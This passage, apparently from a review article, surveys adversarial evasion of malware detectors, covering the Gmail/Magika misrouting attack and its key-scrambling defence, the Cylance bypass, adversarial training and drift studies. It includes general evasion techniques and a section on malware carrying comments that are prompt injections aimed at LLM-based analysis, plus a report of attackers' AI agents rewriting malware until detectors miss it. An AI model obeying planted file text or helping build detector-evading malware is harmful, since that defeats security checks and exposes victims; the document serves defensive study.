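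An earlier program, Gym-malware, showed the same pattern. On one set of files, its trained version reduced the median number of VirusTotal detections from 54 out of 65 to 26, while random edits reduced it to 16. Optimising against one detector favours changes that exploit that detector's weaknesses. Random edits are less efficient, but they may disturb more of the patterns that other products detect.

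Lucas and colleagues' results are a partial exception. Random rewriting reduced the median number of products that detected a file from 55 to about 43 of 68, and guided rewriting reduced it to between 33 and 36, so the guidance carried over to the products to some extent. This is possibly because several of them use learned models that resemble the research detectors, but the experiment cannot separate this from other causes.

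### What counts as a small change

For images, the usual standard is that a person would not notice the change. This has no obvious equivalent for programs, because nobody normally looks at the bytes before a detector classifies the file. Counting changed bytes is a poor substitute, because moving a section a few hundred bytes further along can change the value at almost every later position even though the content is the same.

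The number of bytes needed also depends on how a detector works. In the MAB-Malware experiments, changing a single byte was enough to evade each of the commercial antivirus products for at least some files. One product appeared to rely on a hash of the code section, a short fingerprint that changes completely when any byte does. The EMBER detector was not vulnerable to changes of a few bytes, because its features summarise the whole file, but it was easier to evade overall once the attacker could add large amounts of content.

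File size is a more practical measure, and attacks vary widely in how much they increase it. Lucas and colleagues limited the increase to 5%. In the type collection of the 2026 dataset, GAMMA increased file size by more than 1,000% on average. AMG produced some files of more than a gigabyte, which VirusTotal did not accept. An attacker who has to send a file by email or download it onto a victim's computer would face similar limits.

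An attack can slow a detector down even when it fails to evade it. Ponte and colleagues found that feature extraction takes longer when an attack makes a file larger, and that attacks which get past the early layers force the system to use emulation more often.

For malware, the limit is better defined by what the attacker must preserve and what the defender might notice. He et al. point out that current query-based attacks mostly add harmless-looking features and leave the malicious ones in place. They also found that methods for detecting concept drift flagged a high share of adversarial malware, probably because the additions make files unlike those in the training data. A file can therefore keep all its original behaviour and pass the detector, yet still be statistically unusual.

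## Tests of deployed detectors and observations of real attackers

Researchers have got altered malware past several detectors in everyday use, including Gmail's. No criminal is known to have done so by computing gradients. Criminals mostly use easier methods, and by 2026 some were using language models to rewrite their malware whenever a security product caught it.

Most detectors in the experiments so far were single models whose outputs the attacker could see. A product usually combines models with signatures, rules and human analysts, and an attacker may never learn which of them blocked a file.

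### How Gmail chooses a scanner

Thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every email attachment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail chooses which scanners to run. A fast scanner first checks the attachment for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, other software identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner for that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released as open source, does part of this identification.

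An attacker can exploit this arrangement without fooling the scanner that would recognise the malware. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner for malicious Windows code, and the PDF scanner never examines it.

Google adopted Magika to identify file types because it was more accurate than hand-written rules. Google reports that Magika improved the F1 score for this task by 12% and allowed specialised scanners for malicious documents to examine 11% more files. Magika's developers had said openly that it was not built to withstand attacks, but part of Gmail's security depended on it once Gmail used it to route files.

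The attack was easier because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. Gmail was also using the same parameters as the public version, so Nasr and colleagues could mount a white-box attack on a product in use, which is rarely possible. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, confirmed that the parameters matched by sending several files through Gmail and checking that it behaved like the public model.

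### Misrouting files by changing a few bytes

The attack adapts a method that Andy Zou and colleagues developed against language models. At each step, it uses the gradient to find the positions in the file that most affect Magika's output. It then tries other values at those positions and keeps the change that increases Magika's error most.

Nasr and colleagues tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types it recognised. They changed bytes in each file, at first ignoring whether it would still open. Magika misidentified more than half of the files after fewer than three bytes had changed, and 90% after five. Five bytes are about 0.3% of what Magika reads, but only a millionth of a five-megabyte file.

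A real attacker needs the modified file to still open. Operating systems often recognise a file's type by its first few bytes, and most formats also have an internal structure that must stay intact. In a second test, on seven common formats, the researchers changed only bytes that can vary without breaking the format, such as comments in PDFs, file names in ZIP archives and text fields in PNG images. The attack succeeded 90% of the time with at most 13 changed bytes, and every time with no limit. Office documents needed the most changes.

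These rates measure how often Magika misidentifies a file, and misidentification is only one step towards delivering malware. The 1,130 files were a sample of file types from Magika's test data, and the researchers did not send all of them through Gmail.

### One PDF through Gmail

Nasr and colleagues tested the whole pipeline, but with only one malicious PDF. They got permission from the Gmail team first and sent the file only to another of their own accounts.

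The researchers first had to get the file as far as Magika. Gmail refuses any attachment whose name ends in .exe, and it appears to send every file ending in .pdf to the PDF scanner regardless of how Magika would classify it, so they removed the file extension. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that Gmail's signature check would not stop it. They also altered it to mislead older tools for identifying file types, then changed the bytes needed to mislead Magika, and Gmail delivered the message.

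The PDF still opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux that can identify files by their contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to restore the extension, and some people would hesitate to open such a file. The researchers checked in an isolated environment that the malicious function still worked, but not for all formats.

The demonstration shows that misrouting can defeat the complete system. But it used only one file, so it can't establish a success rate. Other scanners had already missed that PDF, so the result is weak evidence of how Gmail would treat better-known malware.

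### Hiding the production model

As a remedy, Gmail could use a private model that differs from the public one, but an attacker could still try a transfer attack. Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the public design and training code and can collect similar training data.

Retraining the same design from a different random starting point gave some protection. With ten changed bytes, an attack computed on one substitute model succeeded 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. But an attacker can train more substitutes and search for changes that fool all of them. Such changes probably exploit something that every model learns from this kind of data, so the private model is likely to share the weakness.

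The same thing happened with other ways of making the two models differ:

| Difference between the models | Attack using one substitute | Attack using many substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 35% success with ten bytes | Nearly as effective as a direct attack |
| Network architecture | Less effective than against the same architecture | More effective, though success is not guaranteed |
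| Which 1,536 bytes the model reads | Much less effective | Over 90% success |
| Direction of the gradients | Less effective | Far fewer bytes needed for 90% success |

The defender creates the difference in the last row by fine-tuning the public model until its gradients point in different directions from the private model's. An attacker who knows about this can fine-tune substitutes in the same way. If the defender hides which bytes the model reads, the attacker can send test files with shifted contents, observe how the target classifies them, and narrow down the possible positions before training substitutes.

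The researchers also tried adversarial training on Magika, changing up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes in each training file. This protected the model against changes of the size used in training, but attacks that changed more bytes succeeded almost every time. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% when training used 10-byte changes, and to below 90% with 15-byte changes.

### Scrambling the input with a secret key

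The defence that held up scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before they reach the network. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that divides Magika's input into 96 blocks of 16 bytes. Each round of AES replaces bytes according to a fixed table, rearranges and mixes them within the block, and combines the result with the key. The private network is trained to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key can't tell how changing the file will change that network's input, and a substitute network trained with another key receives different input for the same file.

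Nasr and colleagues scrambled the data with only one round of AES, because accuracy fell significantly as they added rounds. One full round spreads a change in one byte to four bytes of its block, and two rounds spread it to all 16. After the ten or more rounds of standard AES, two blocks that differ in a single byte no longer resemble each other, so a network that identifies PDFs by their similar openings could learn much less from fully encrypted files. Nasr and colleagues also scrambled each block separately, because making each block depend on the previous ones reduced accuracy.

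In tests of the defence, an attacker with 512 substitutes, each trained with a different key, succeeded only 20% of the time even when changing 50 bytes. Some of those successes may have been ordinary errors, because changing many bytes at random also misleads the network. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Google deployed the defence in Gmail, and the published attack no longer works there.

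A secret cipher key is harder to find by search than a secret choice of which bytes the model reads, because there are only so many sensible places to read from and far too many keys to try. The protection depends on keeping the key secret, and it addresses only transfer attacks. Someone who could submit enough test files to the real system could still search for a change that works, and would do better than the attacker with 512 substitutes.

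### Cylance's detector and its bias towards a game

Six years earlier, a much simpler attack worked against CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product whose neural network classified programs as malicious or harmless. In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that the network was strongly biased towards a particular video game. Appending text strings from the game to a malicious file often made the network classify the file as harmless. SC Media reported that Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

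According to Skylight's summary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. One of the researchers told SearchSecurity that the analysis and write-up took about a week (*Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*). In terms of the earlier theory, the added strings outweighed the evidence of malware, which was still in the file.

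Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the method as a "universal bypass". The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about security flaws, reported a success rate of about 85% alongside the 50% that Cylance found in its own tests (*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass*, 2019). It concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, because its researchers did not regard the bias as a software vulnerability. In *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, Loeb (2019) criticised the lack of warning as a departure from normal practice. Within three days, Cylance released a patch that added checks for manipulated features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper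 with.

Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem, but the CERT Coordination Center was more doubtful. CERT expected the patch to stop the known strings from working and make similar attacks harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room for tampering. It based this partly on image recognition, where researchers had repeatedly deceived networks of the same general kind. It advised customers not to rely on one layer of detection.

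### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

The antivirus company Kaspersky tested a network it had built to resemble the one in its product. It trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and set the threshold so that one harmless file in 100,000 would cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

Kaspersky allowed its simulated attacker to add sections and strings to a file but not to remove anything. With full knowledge of the network, the attacker got about 89% of the detected malware through. Changing only the strings got 80% through, and changing only the statistics of the added sections got 73% through. These changes were tailored to each file. When Kaspersky instead averaged the successful sections into one and added it to every file, only 17% got through, and using a small set of such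 averages raised this to between 25% and 30%.

A company may keep its model on its own servers. The customer's computer extracts the features and sends them to the server, which returns a verdict. An attacker can copy the feature extraction from the installed program and use the verdicts to label a collection of files, but cannot see the model. Kaspersky simulated such an attack by training substitutes with different architectures on new files. As in the Gmail study, hiding the model's parameters gave little protection by itself. Attacks computed on the substitutes needed more steps but were about as successful as the white-box attack, and sometimes more so.

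Training a second network on the first one's scores failed as a defence, and so did adding random sections and strings during training. A third defence, which helped somewhat, scores each file several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, because the scores of altered files vary more. It detected half of the altered malware but also wrongly flagged about 10% of the unaltered malware as altered.

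Kaspersky argues that fooling this kind of model does not defeat its product, because the product also uses signatures, behaviour, other models and human analysts. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only the one network.

### The few bytes that decide an antivirus verdict

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, studied how ten commercial antivirus products and one open-source product scan files. They used 241,070 Windows programs, about half of them malicious. For each malicious file that a product detected, they masked parts of the file and scanned it again to find which bytes the verdict depended on. This took about 67 scans per file on average.

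In 93% of cases, fewer than 20 bytes determined the verdict. The researchers could check their method on the open-source product because its signatures are public. When they could locate the signature that matched a file, the bytes they had found overlapped with it 97% of the time.

They then trained a separate network for each product to predict the decisive regions in files it had not seen. The networks matched the products' verdicts on 97.4% of test files and located 85% of the decisive bytes. To check that these regions mattered, the researchers altered them in malicious files in a way meant to preserve behaviour. They compared the results with those of GAMMA, which adds content from harmless programs, and MalGuise, another general method of altering Windows malware. All figures are averages over the 11 products, except the last column, which comes from a separate test of 48 programs.

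| Method | Files that evaded the product | Size of the change relative to the file | Programs that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 9.4% | 345% | 44 of 48 |
| MalGuise | 20.9% | 11% | 39 of 48 |
| Altering the predicted regions | 83.8% | 3% | 44 of 48 |

The gap most likely arises because these products rely heavily on short, fixed patterns. Adding harmless content to a file can outweigh the evidence of malware in a model that sums or averages its inputs, but it does not remove a fixed pattern. The comparison also somewhat favoured the new method. GAMMA and MalGuise received their feedback from the researchers' networks instead of the products, and those networks had been trained to detect malware despite added content.

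Attackers can also cause false alarms when a detector depends on a few bytes. Yang and colleagues inserted predicted regions into harmless programs and misled nine of the 11 products. Those nine flagged 81% of the altered programs on average.

The results weakened slowly as the products were updated. Across the seven products the researchers could follow for seven months, agreement with the networks fell from 97.5% to 95.9%, and the evasion rate fell by about seven percentage points.

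The study tested only how products scan stored files. A product might still stop the same malware when it runs, or after checking it against the vendor's servers. The researchers also excluded files larger than one megabyte and concentrated on malware with fewer than 20 decisive bytes, which may have favoured simpler detection rules.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

All of these attacks came from researchers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual criminals work differently. The six authors came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton.

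Their main argument is that criminals want to deliver spam or malware at the lowest cost, and misleading a model with gradients is rarely the cheapest way. They cite Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expense lies in building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, not in computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asks why a company should prioritise this threat when so many simpler attacks already get through.

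The structure of real systems makes gradients even less useful. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of normal users. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of deep network that researchers usually attack. The first layer is likely to stop someone who sends thousands of test posts to learn about that network, and attackers usually can't tell which layer blocked them.

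Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for evidence of what attackers do. In August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports, of which two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Even a report about evasion may describe the work of researchers rather than attackers, as the Cylance bypass shows.

For more direct evidence, they examined a commercial detector that uses image recognition to find phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022, its results were uncertain for 9,174 pages. Two of the authors went through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple visual tricks. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped it in 20. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading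 text in images.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work against a commercial detector. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the study included only pages that left the detector uncertain. It would have missed any attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. The paper also acknowledges that a finished page does not reveal how it was made, and that to be certain, one would have to ask the attacker.

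In a 2021 contest, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but evaded seven detectors, which returned a score for every page submitted. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned to train substitute models, but this would have taken too many queries, so they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. The winning team had two people and was the last of the four to finish, after 42 days, though it spent some of that time watching how the others were doing. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. Researchers often use the number of queries to measure how much an attack requires, but it is a poor guide to the human effort involved.

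Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 63% used image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five of the 88 papers ran experiments on a real system.

The claim in the paper's title, that real attackers don't compute gradients, remains unproven. When Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) presented the paper at a conference, they ended by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still reports no concrete evidence that a real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new observations.

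Nasr and colleagues accept the general point but consider Gmail an exception. Hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner is laborious, but an attacker with the public version of Magika could have misled the router by changing a few bytes. They note that gradients were helpful but not necessary for this, because an attacker could instead make random changes and keep the best ones.

### What criminals have done with AI

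Many news reports from 2025 and 2026 describe criminals using language models, but most do not concern adversarial examples. According to Gadget's *AI advances malware threat* (2026), Kaspersky's experts found that language models were generating substantial portions of malicious software. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes a program called CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries four language models before selecting its next action. Neither finding shows that anyone changed a file to mislead a detector.

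Code from a language model can evade detection even if nobody designed it to. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in that the security company Huntress investigated in June 2026. The intruder had logged in with stolen credentials and run a script, apparently written by a language model, that mapped the organisation's users and computers. Since the script was unique, no antivirus company could have had a signature for it. Nothing in the report indicates that the intruder tested the script against a detector.

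*Malware with AI-Powered Code Mutations* (Pereira, 2025) reports that Google warned in November 2025 that it had found early signs of malware that can use AI to rewrite its own code. Such a program might evade detection by looking different on each scan.

Some criminals target the models that defenders use. Security teams increasingly extract the text from a suspicious file and ask a language model to assess it. Because the model receives the analyst's question and the file's text together, it may treat a sentence in the file as an instruction. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 malware samples from four families that exploit this. Cisco Talos, a security research group, collected them between January 2025 and July 2026.

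The earliest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI systems that they need not analyse the file, falsely claiming that it only generates prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the following 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

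These files are adversarial examples, and they match what Apruzzese and colleagues describe: someone wrote a sentence that seemed likely to work, and others copied it. The samples show what criminals have tried, but only tests have measured how well it works. In those tests, the best techniques influenced the outcome in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time. The added text may help defenders, because it must be readable for a language model to respond to it. A scanner can therefore search for it, and Talos treats it as a sign of malware.

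The clearest account of criminals adapting to detectors is a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude. Antipov (2026) summarises the report, which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, in *Касперский нашёл вредонос?*. Attackers had AI agents monitor whether security products were detecting their malware. When one did, the agents worked out which parts had given the malware away, changed them, and rebuilt and redeployed the program, repeating this until the products no longer detected it. The attackers used the resulting tools in real operations, including phishing.

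In effect, this is a black-box attack that uses detections as feedback, much like the searches that researchers run. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which saw the misuse on its own service and blocked the accounts involved. Anthropic describes these as its most notable cases of misuse, so they don't show how common the practice is. Antipov's summary gives no success rate. Antipov also notes that the episode involves no named antivirus product, although the summary's headline mentions Kaspersky.

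If such agents become common, the economic argument will change, but not necessarily in a way that favours gradient-based attacks. Berlin described the engineering as the expensive part of an attack, and the agents in Anthropic's account did much of that work. They could rewrite a program and retest it without knowing the detector's parameters. Anthropic thinks attackers could, at least in theory, adapt their tools this way faster than defenders can develop and distribute new static detections.

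## Defences tested by attack and over time

In the σ-binary tests, only defences that used adversarial training made evasion noticeably harder. They trained on altered feature vectors, which can be generated almost instantly. Adversarial training takes far longer for a detector that reads whole programs, because realistic training examples must be altered programs that still work.

### Training on attacked programs

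In each round of adversarial training, the defender takes a small batch of files and attacks some of them, using full knowledge of the network as it currently stands. The attacked malware keeps its malicious label. The defender then measures the network's error on attacked and unaltered files together and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce it. Over many rounds, this approximates

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ \tfrac12 \max_{x' \in P(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) + \tfrac12 L(f_\theta(x), y) \Big]$$

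where $L$ measures the error and $P(x)$ contains the altered versions of file $x$ that behave like the original. The attacks must start afresh in every round, because changes that misled the old parameters may not mislead the new ones. Unlike in linear regression, no formula gives the inner maximum, so the defender has to search for it and may miss the worst case.

The search is also slow. Rewriting a program's instructions in place took 4,424 seconds per file on average. One pass through a large training set needed 55,000 batches with four attacked files each, which would take about 31 years of computing. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, stopped each attack after at most ten rounds instead of 200, since the first few rounds have most of the effect. They also made the code faster, which cut a five-round attack from 2,116 seconds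 to 132, and ran more than 140 attacks in parallel on 13 servers. One pass then took between one and ten days.

They trained MalConv against three attacks from earlier research: rewriting instructions in place, moving code to a new part of the file, and appending bytes. They then attacked each trained network again, with full knowledge of its new parameters and up to 200 rounds per file. The best networks reduced the success rate of moving code from 90% to 5%, of rewriting instructions from 26% to 6%, and of appending bytes from 84% to 30%.

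Training on random changes of the same kinds gave much less protection, as random noise had for images. The attack still succeeded 78% of the time against a network trained on randomly moved code, compared with 13% against one trained on the guided version. More aggressive training could also make the network worse. When the training attacks appended up to 5% of a file's size, the network's detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 96% to 17%, and the attack's success rate rose.

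### Known attacks and new ones

A year later, members of the same group compared the trained networks and added GreedyBlock, a method that takes less compute (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, 2024). The table gives each attack's success rate when files could grow by up to 5%, and the detection rate on unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

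| Training | Rewriting | Moving code | Appended bytes | Malware detected without attack | Days of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% | 99% | 95% | 96% | – |
| On rewriting | 7% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 341 |
| On moving code | 13% | 11% | 71% | 93% | 117 |
| On appended bytes | 19% | 80% | 50% | 87% | 6 |
| On all three | 13% | 21% | 33% | 91% | 173 |
| GreedyBlock | 10% | 16% | 17% | 96% | 11 |

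The network trained on the rewriting attack resists little else. A network trained on all three attacks resists them all, but it misses 9% of unaltered malware instead of 4%.

GreedyBlock saves time by not requiring modified programs to still run. It finds one to five blocks of bytes that strongly influence the verdict and overwrites them with misleading bytes. It modifies only one file per batch, which helps preserve accuracy on ordinary files. The method also switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from depending on a few bytes.

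GreedyBlock does not train on any of the three test attacks, so its results are better evidence of protection against new attacks than those in the other rows. But its blocks are designed to imitate the runs of misleading bytes that two of the attacks insert. The researchers also trained 375 versions with different settings and reported the one that did best on the same 100 malicious files, so the success rates in the last row are probably somewhat too low.

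In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) try to reduce the computation needed when the detector runs. Their defence scores each EMBER feature vector ten times while randomly switching off parts of the network. If the scores disagree, it rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second model that uses basic file properties. Attacks succeeded against this defence 34.4% of the time on average, compared with 28.6% against adversarial training. It detected 93.0% of unaltered malware, compared with 91.8% for adversarial training.

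Clean accuracy was 91.0%, only 0.4 points below the undefended network. The paper defines this as the share of harmless files classified correctly, so about 9% of harmless files would cause a false alarm. The paper's claim that the defence is 5.7 times more efficient than adversarial training is also doubtful. It is based on the defence taking 1.76 times as long to run as the undefended network, but adversarial training slows down fitting a network, not running it.

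### A detector with several layers

Ponte and colleagues built their compound detector from three components. The first pairs 236 public signatures with a list of known harmless Windows files. The second is an ensemble of decision trees that uses EMBER features, and the third is Nebula, a transformer that processes an emulator's report of what the program did.

In the standard version, every file that the first two layers do not flag goes to the emulator, unless it is on the list of harmless files. Most harmless programs therefore pass through the whole system, and the average file takes more than four seconds. To save time, the researchers gave the decision trees two thresholds. The system accepts a file if the trees estimate a probability of malware below $\delta$ and flags it if the estimate is above $1 - \delta$. Only files in between go to the emulator. This made the system about ten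 times faster.

The same filter can shrink Nebula's training set. With the largest $\delta$ tested, 0.037, Nebula needed 3,373 reports instead of 67,611. At 8.1 seconds per file, that cuts emulation time from about 152 hours to under eight. The system still caught about 96% of malware with 1% false positives. Sending more files to the emulator lowered the detection rate of the filtered systems, because Nebula is less accurate than the decision trees.

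Under attack, the standard version did best in nearly every test. Its emulator examines files no matter how harmless they look to the decision trees, whereas an attacker can evade the filtered version by pushing the trees' estimate below 0.037. The Nebula model trained on 3,373 reports also detected almost none of the altered malware that reached the emulator. Lowering the threshold $\delta$ to about 0.003 gave a better compromise. Even the version with reduced training data then detected, on average, less than 10% fewer attacked files than the standard version.

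An evaluation on ordinary files would have favoured the fastest system and missed its main weakness. The researchers recommend the standard version if a delay of several seconds per file is acceptable.

### Ranking 30 detectors

*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) ranked 30 static Windows detectors after training them all on the same roughly 600,000 files from 2017 or earlier. One is an ensemble of decision trees that uses EMBER features. Five are neural networks that read bytes directly or treat the file as an image. The other 24 are variants of four of those networks, modified with methods designed to provide certificates.

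Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and its overall score is their average:

- **Initial performance** is the F1 on test files from the same period as the training data.
- **Stability** is the average F1 on files from January 2019 to April 2022, weighted by the number of files in each four-month period.
- **Robustness** is the share of attacked malware still detected, averaged over changes ranging from a few bytes to several megabytes.
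- **Speed** is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the average number of seconds per file on an ordinary processor.

| Detector | Initial performance | Stability | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads the first 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
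| ResNet18, a network that reads the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The decision trees came first and BBDnn second. On initial performance alone, MalConv would have looked as good as the decision trees. The ranking depends on weighting the scores equally. Without the speed score, one of the certificate-based variants rises from 22nd place to fourth.

The robustness scores of the top two do not show how well they would resist a determined attacker. BBDnn ignores everything after the first 100 KB, so much of the content that the attacks added had no effect on it. An attacker who knew this would concentrate the changes at the start of the file. The decision trees' score of 0.80 does not mean that they would stop 80% of determined attackers. In Košťál and Jureček's dataset, 94.8% of the detected files evaded a detector of the same design after alteration. The two figures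 are not directly comparable, because Košťál and Jureček kept the best result from several attack programs, while the benchmark averages over changes of many sizes and uses a different set of attacks.

*EXE-Bench* leaves out adversarially trained detectors because the fastest earlier training method took 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the code for the training attacks was unavailable or incomplete. As a result, nobody has compared GreedyBlock with the winning decision trees on equal terms.

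### Why robustness can fade with time

Suppose a DREBIN-style detector gives a typical malicious app a score of 3 above the threshold, and each string an attacker adds lowers the score by 0.3, so evasion takes ten additions. Two years later, new malware uses different system calls and contains fewer of the strings the detector associates with malware, so a typical app scores only 1 above the threshold. The detector still catches it, and accuracy looks unchanged, but an attacker now needs only four additions to evade detection.

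Retraining on recent files can restore a detector's accuracy without restoring its robustness. The new weights are fitted to unattacked files, so they can still depend heavily on a few strings that are easy to add. A defender who uses adversarial training must therefore attack the new files as well, at every update.

### Twelve years of Android apps

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) measured both kinds of loss on KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. One part of the collection comes from emulators and the other, with 78,137 apps, from real phones. The study used 166 declared features, such as permissions, and 288 counts of system calls that the apps made while running. It compared three ways of using a detector:

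- training and testing on apps from the same year
- training on one year and testing on later years without any update
- retraining on a growing window that contains all data up to a given year, then testing on later apps.

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same training data, attacked it with the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues, and tested the altered feature vectors on seven other classifiers. After rounding to valid values, the attack changed about four or five features per app. Without updates, the classifiers' accuracy under attack fell further below its level for training and test data from the same year as the time between training and testing grew. The rank correlation between this time gap and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.76.

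The next table compares training on the growing window with training on a single year. Attack success here means the share of all correct predictions, including those for harmless apps, that the attack reversed.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% |
| | Growing window | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% |
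| Declared, real phones | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% |
| | Growing window | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| System calls, emulator | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% |
| | Growing window | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% |
| System calls, real phones | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% |
| | Growing window | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% |

For declared features, retraining reduced the loss relative to same-year testing from 10.5 to 3.6 points on the emulator and from 9.6 to 1.4 on real phones. The real-phone figure overstates the benefit, because accuracy under attack rose there by only 1.9 points. Most of the remaining reduction seems to come from a lower same-year baseline. For system calls, the growing window lowered accuracy with and without an attack, perhaps because old behaviour diluted the recent data.

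The paper concludes that retraining reduces the loss of robustness without eliminating it. That conclusion fits the results for the declared features, but attack success rose in all four comparisons. The figures summarise many pairs of years and seven classifiers and do not combine exactly, so small differences between them mean little.

A second attack never succeeded, but only because rounding to valid feature values erased most of its changes. The researchers checked this and did not count the failure as robustness. Their data show that vulnerability is associated with time but do not establish a cause. They also altered only feature vectors and did not build any apps.

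### Attacking a detector that adapts to new malware

Some detectors are designed to keep up with drift using few new labels. One of them, AdvDA, converts each Windows file to an image and trains a network to extract features that look alike for old and new files. A second network is trained to tell old files from new ones by these features, and the first is trained to prevent it. The "adversarial" in AdvDA's full name, adversarial domain adaptation, refers to this contest between the networks, not to adversarial examples.

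Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested whether AdvDA withstands attack. They trained it on malware from March to May 2024. For each later month, they updated it with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the following month. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared in the month before.

The researchers used two attacks. Projected gradient descent changes every pixel of the image slightly, without checking that a program could produce the result. MalGuise edits the program itself, redirecting function calls through added code that leaves their effect unchanged. It uses the detector's score to choose which calls to redirect. They then retrained AdvDA on attacked versions of either the new files alone or both the old and new files.

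| Training | Pixel attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Malware detected without attack | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Small pixel changes, old and new files | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Larger pixel changes, old and new files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

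The pixel attack in the table could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, four times the limit used for the "small" training changes. Neither kind of training gave much protection against the other attack. Old files helped against pixel changes, which affect every image in much the same way. But MalGuise's edits depend on the individual program, and training on attacked old files lowered the detection rate by more than half for a gain of two points.

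The most practical result is in the fourth row, where attacking only the new files reduced MalGuise's success by more than half, with almost no loss of detection and less than an hour of computing per update.

It is less clear why MalGuise did so poorly against the undefended detector, when it evaded MalConv over 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that a network first trained on photographs relies on overall structure, so small local changes have little effect on it, but the image-based network in *EXE-Bench* failed against the weakest attacks in that benchmark. The choice of test files may be part of the explanation. To compare all models fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that every model had detected, which left between 54 and 541 files depending on the month and threshold. These were the easiest files to recognise, so they were probably also among the hardest to disguise.

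### Attackers who know the defence

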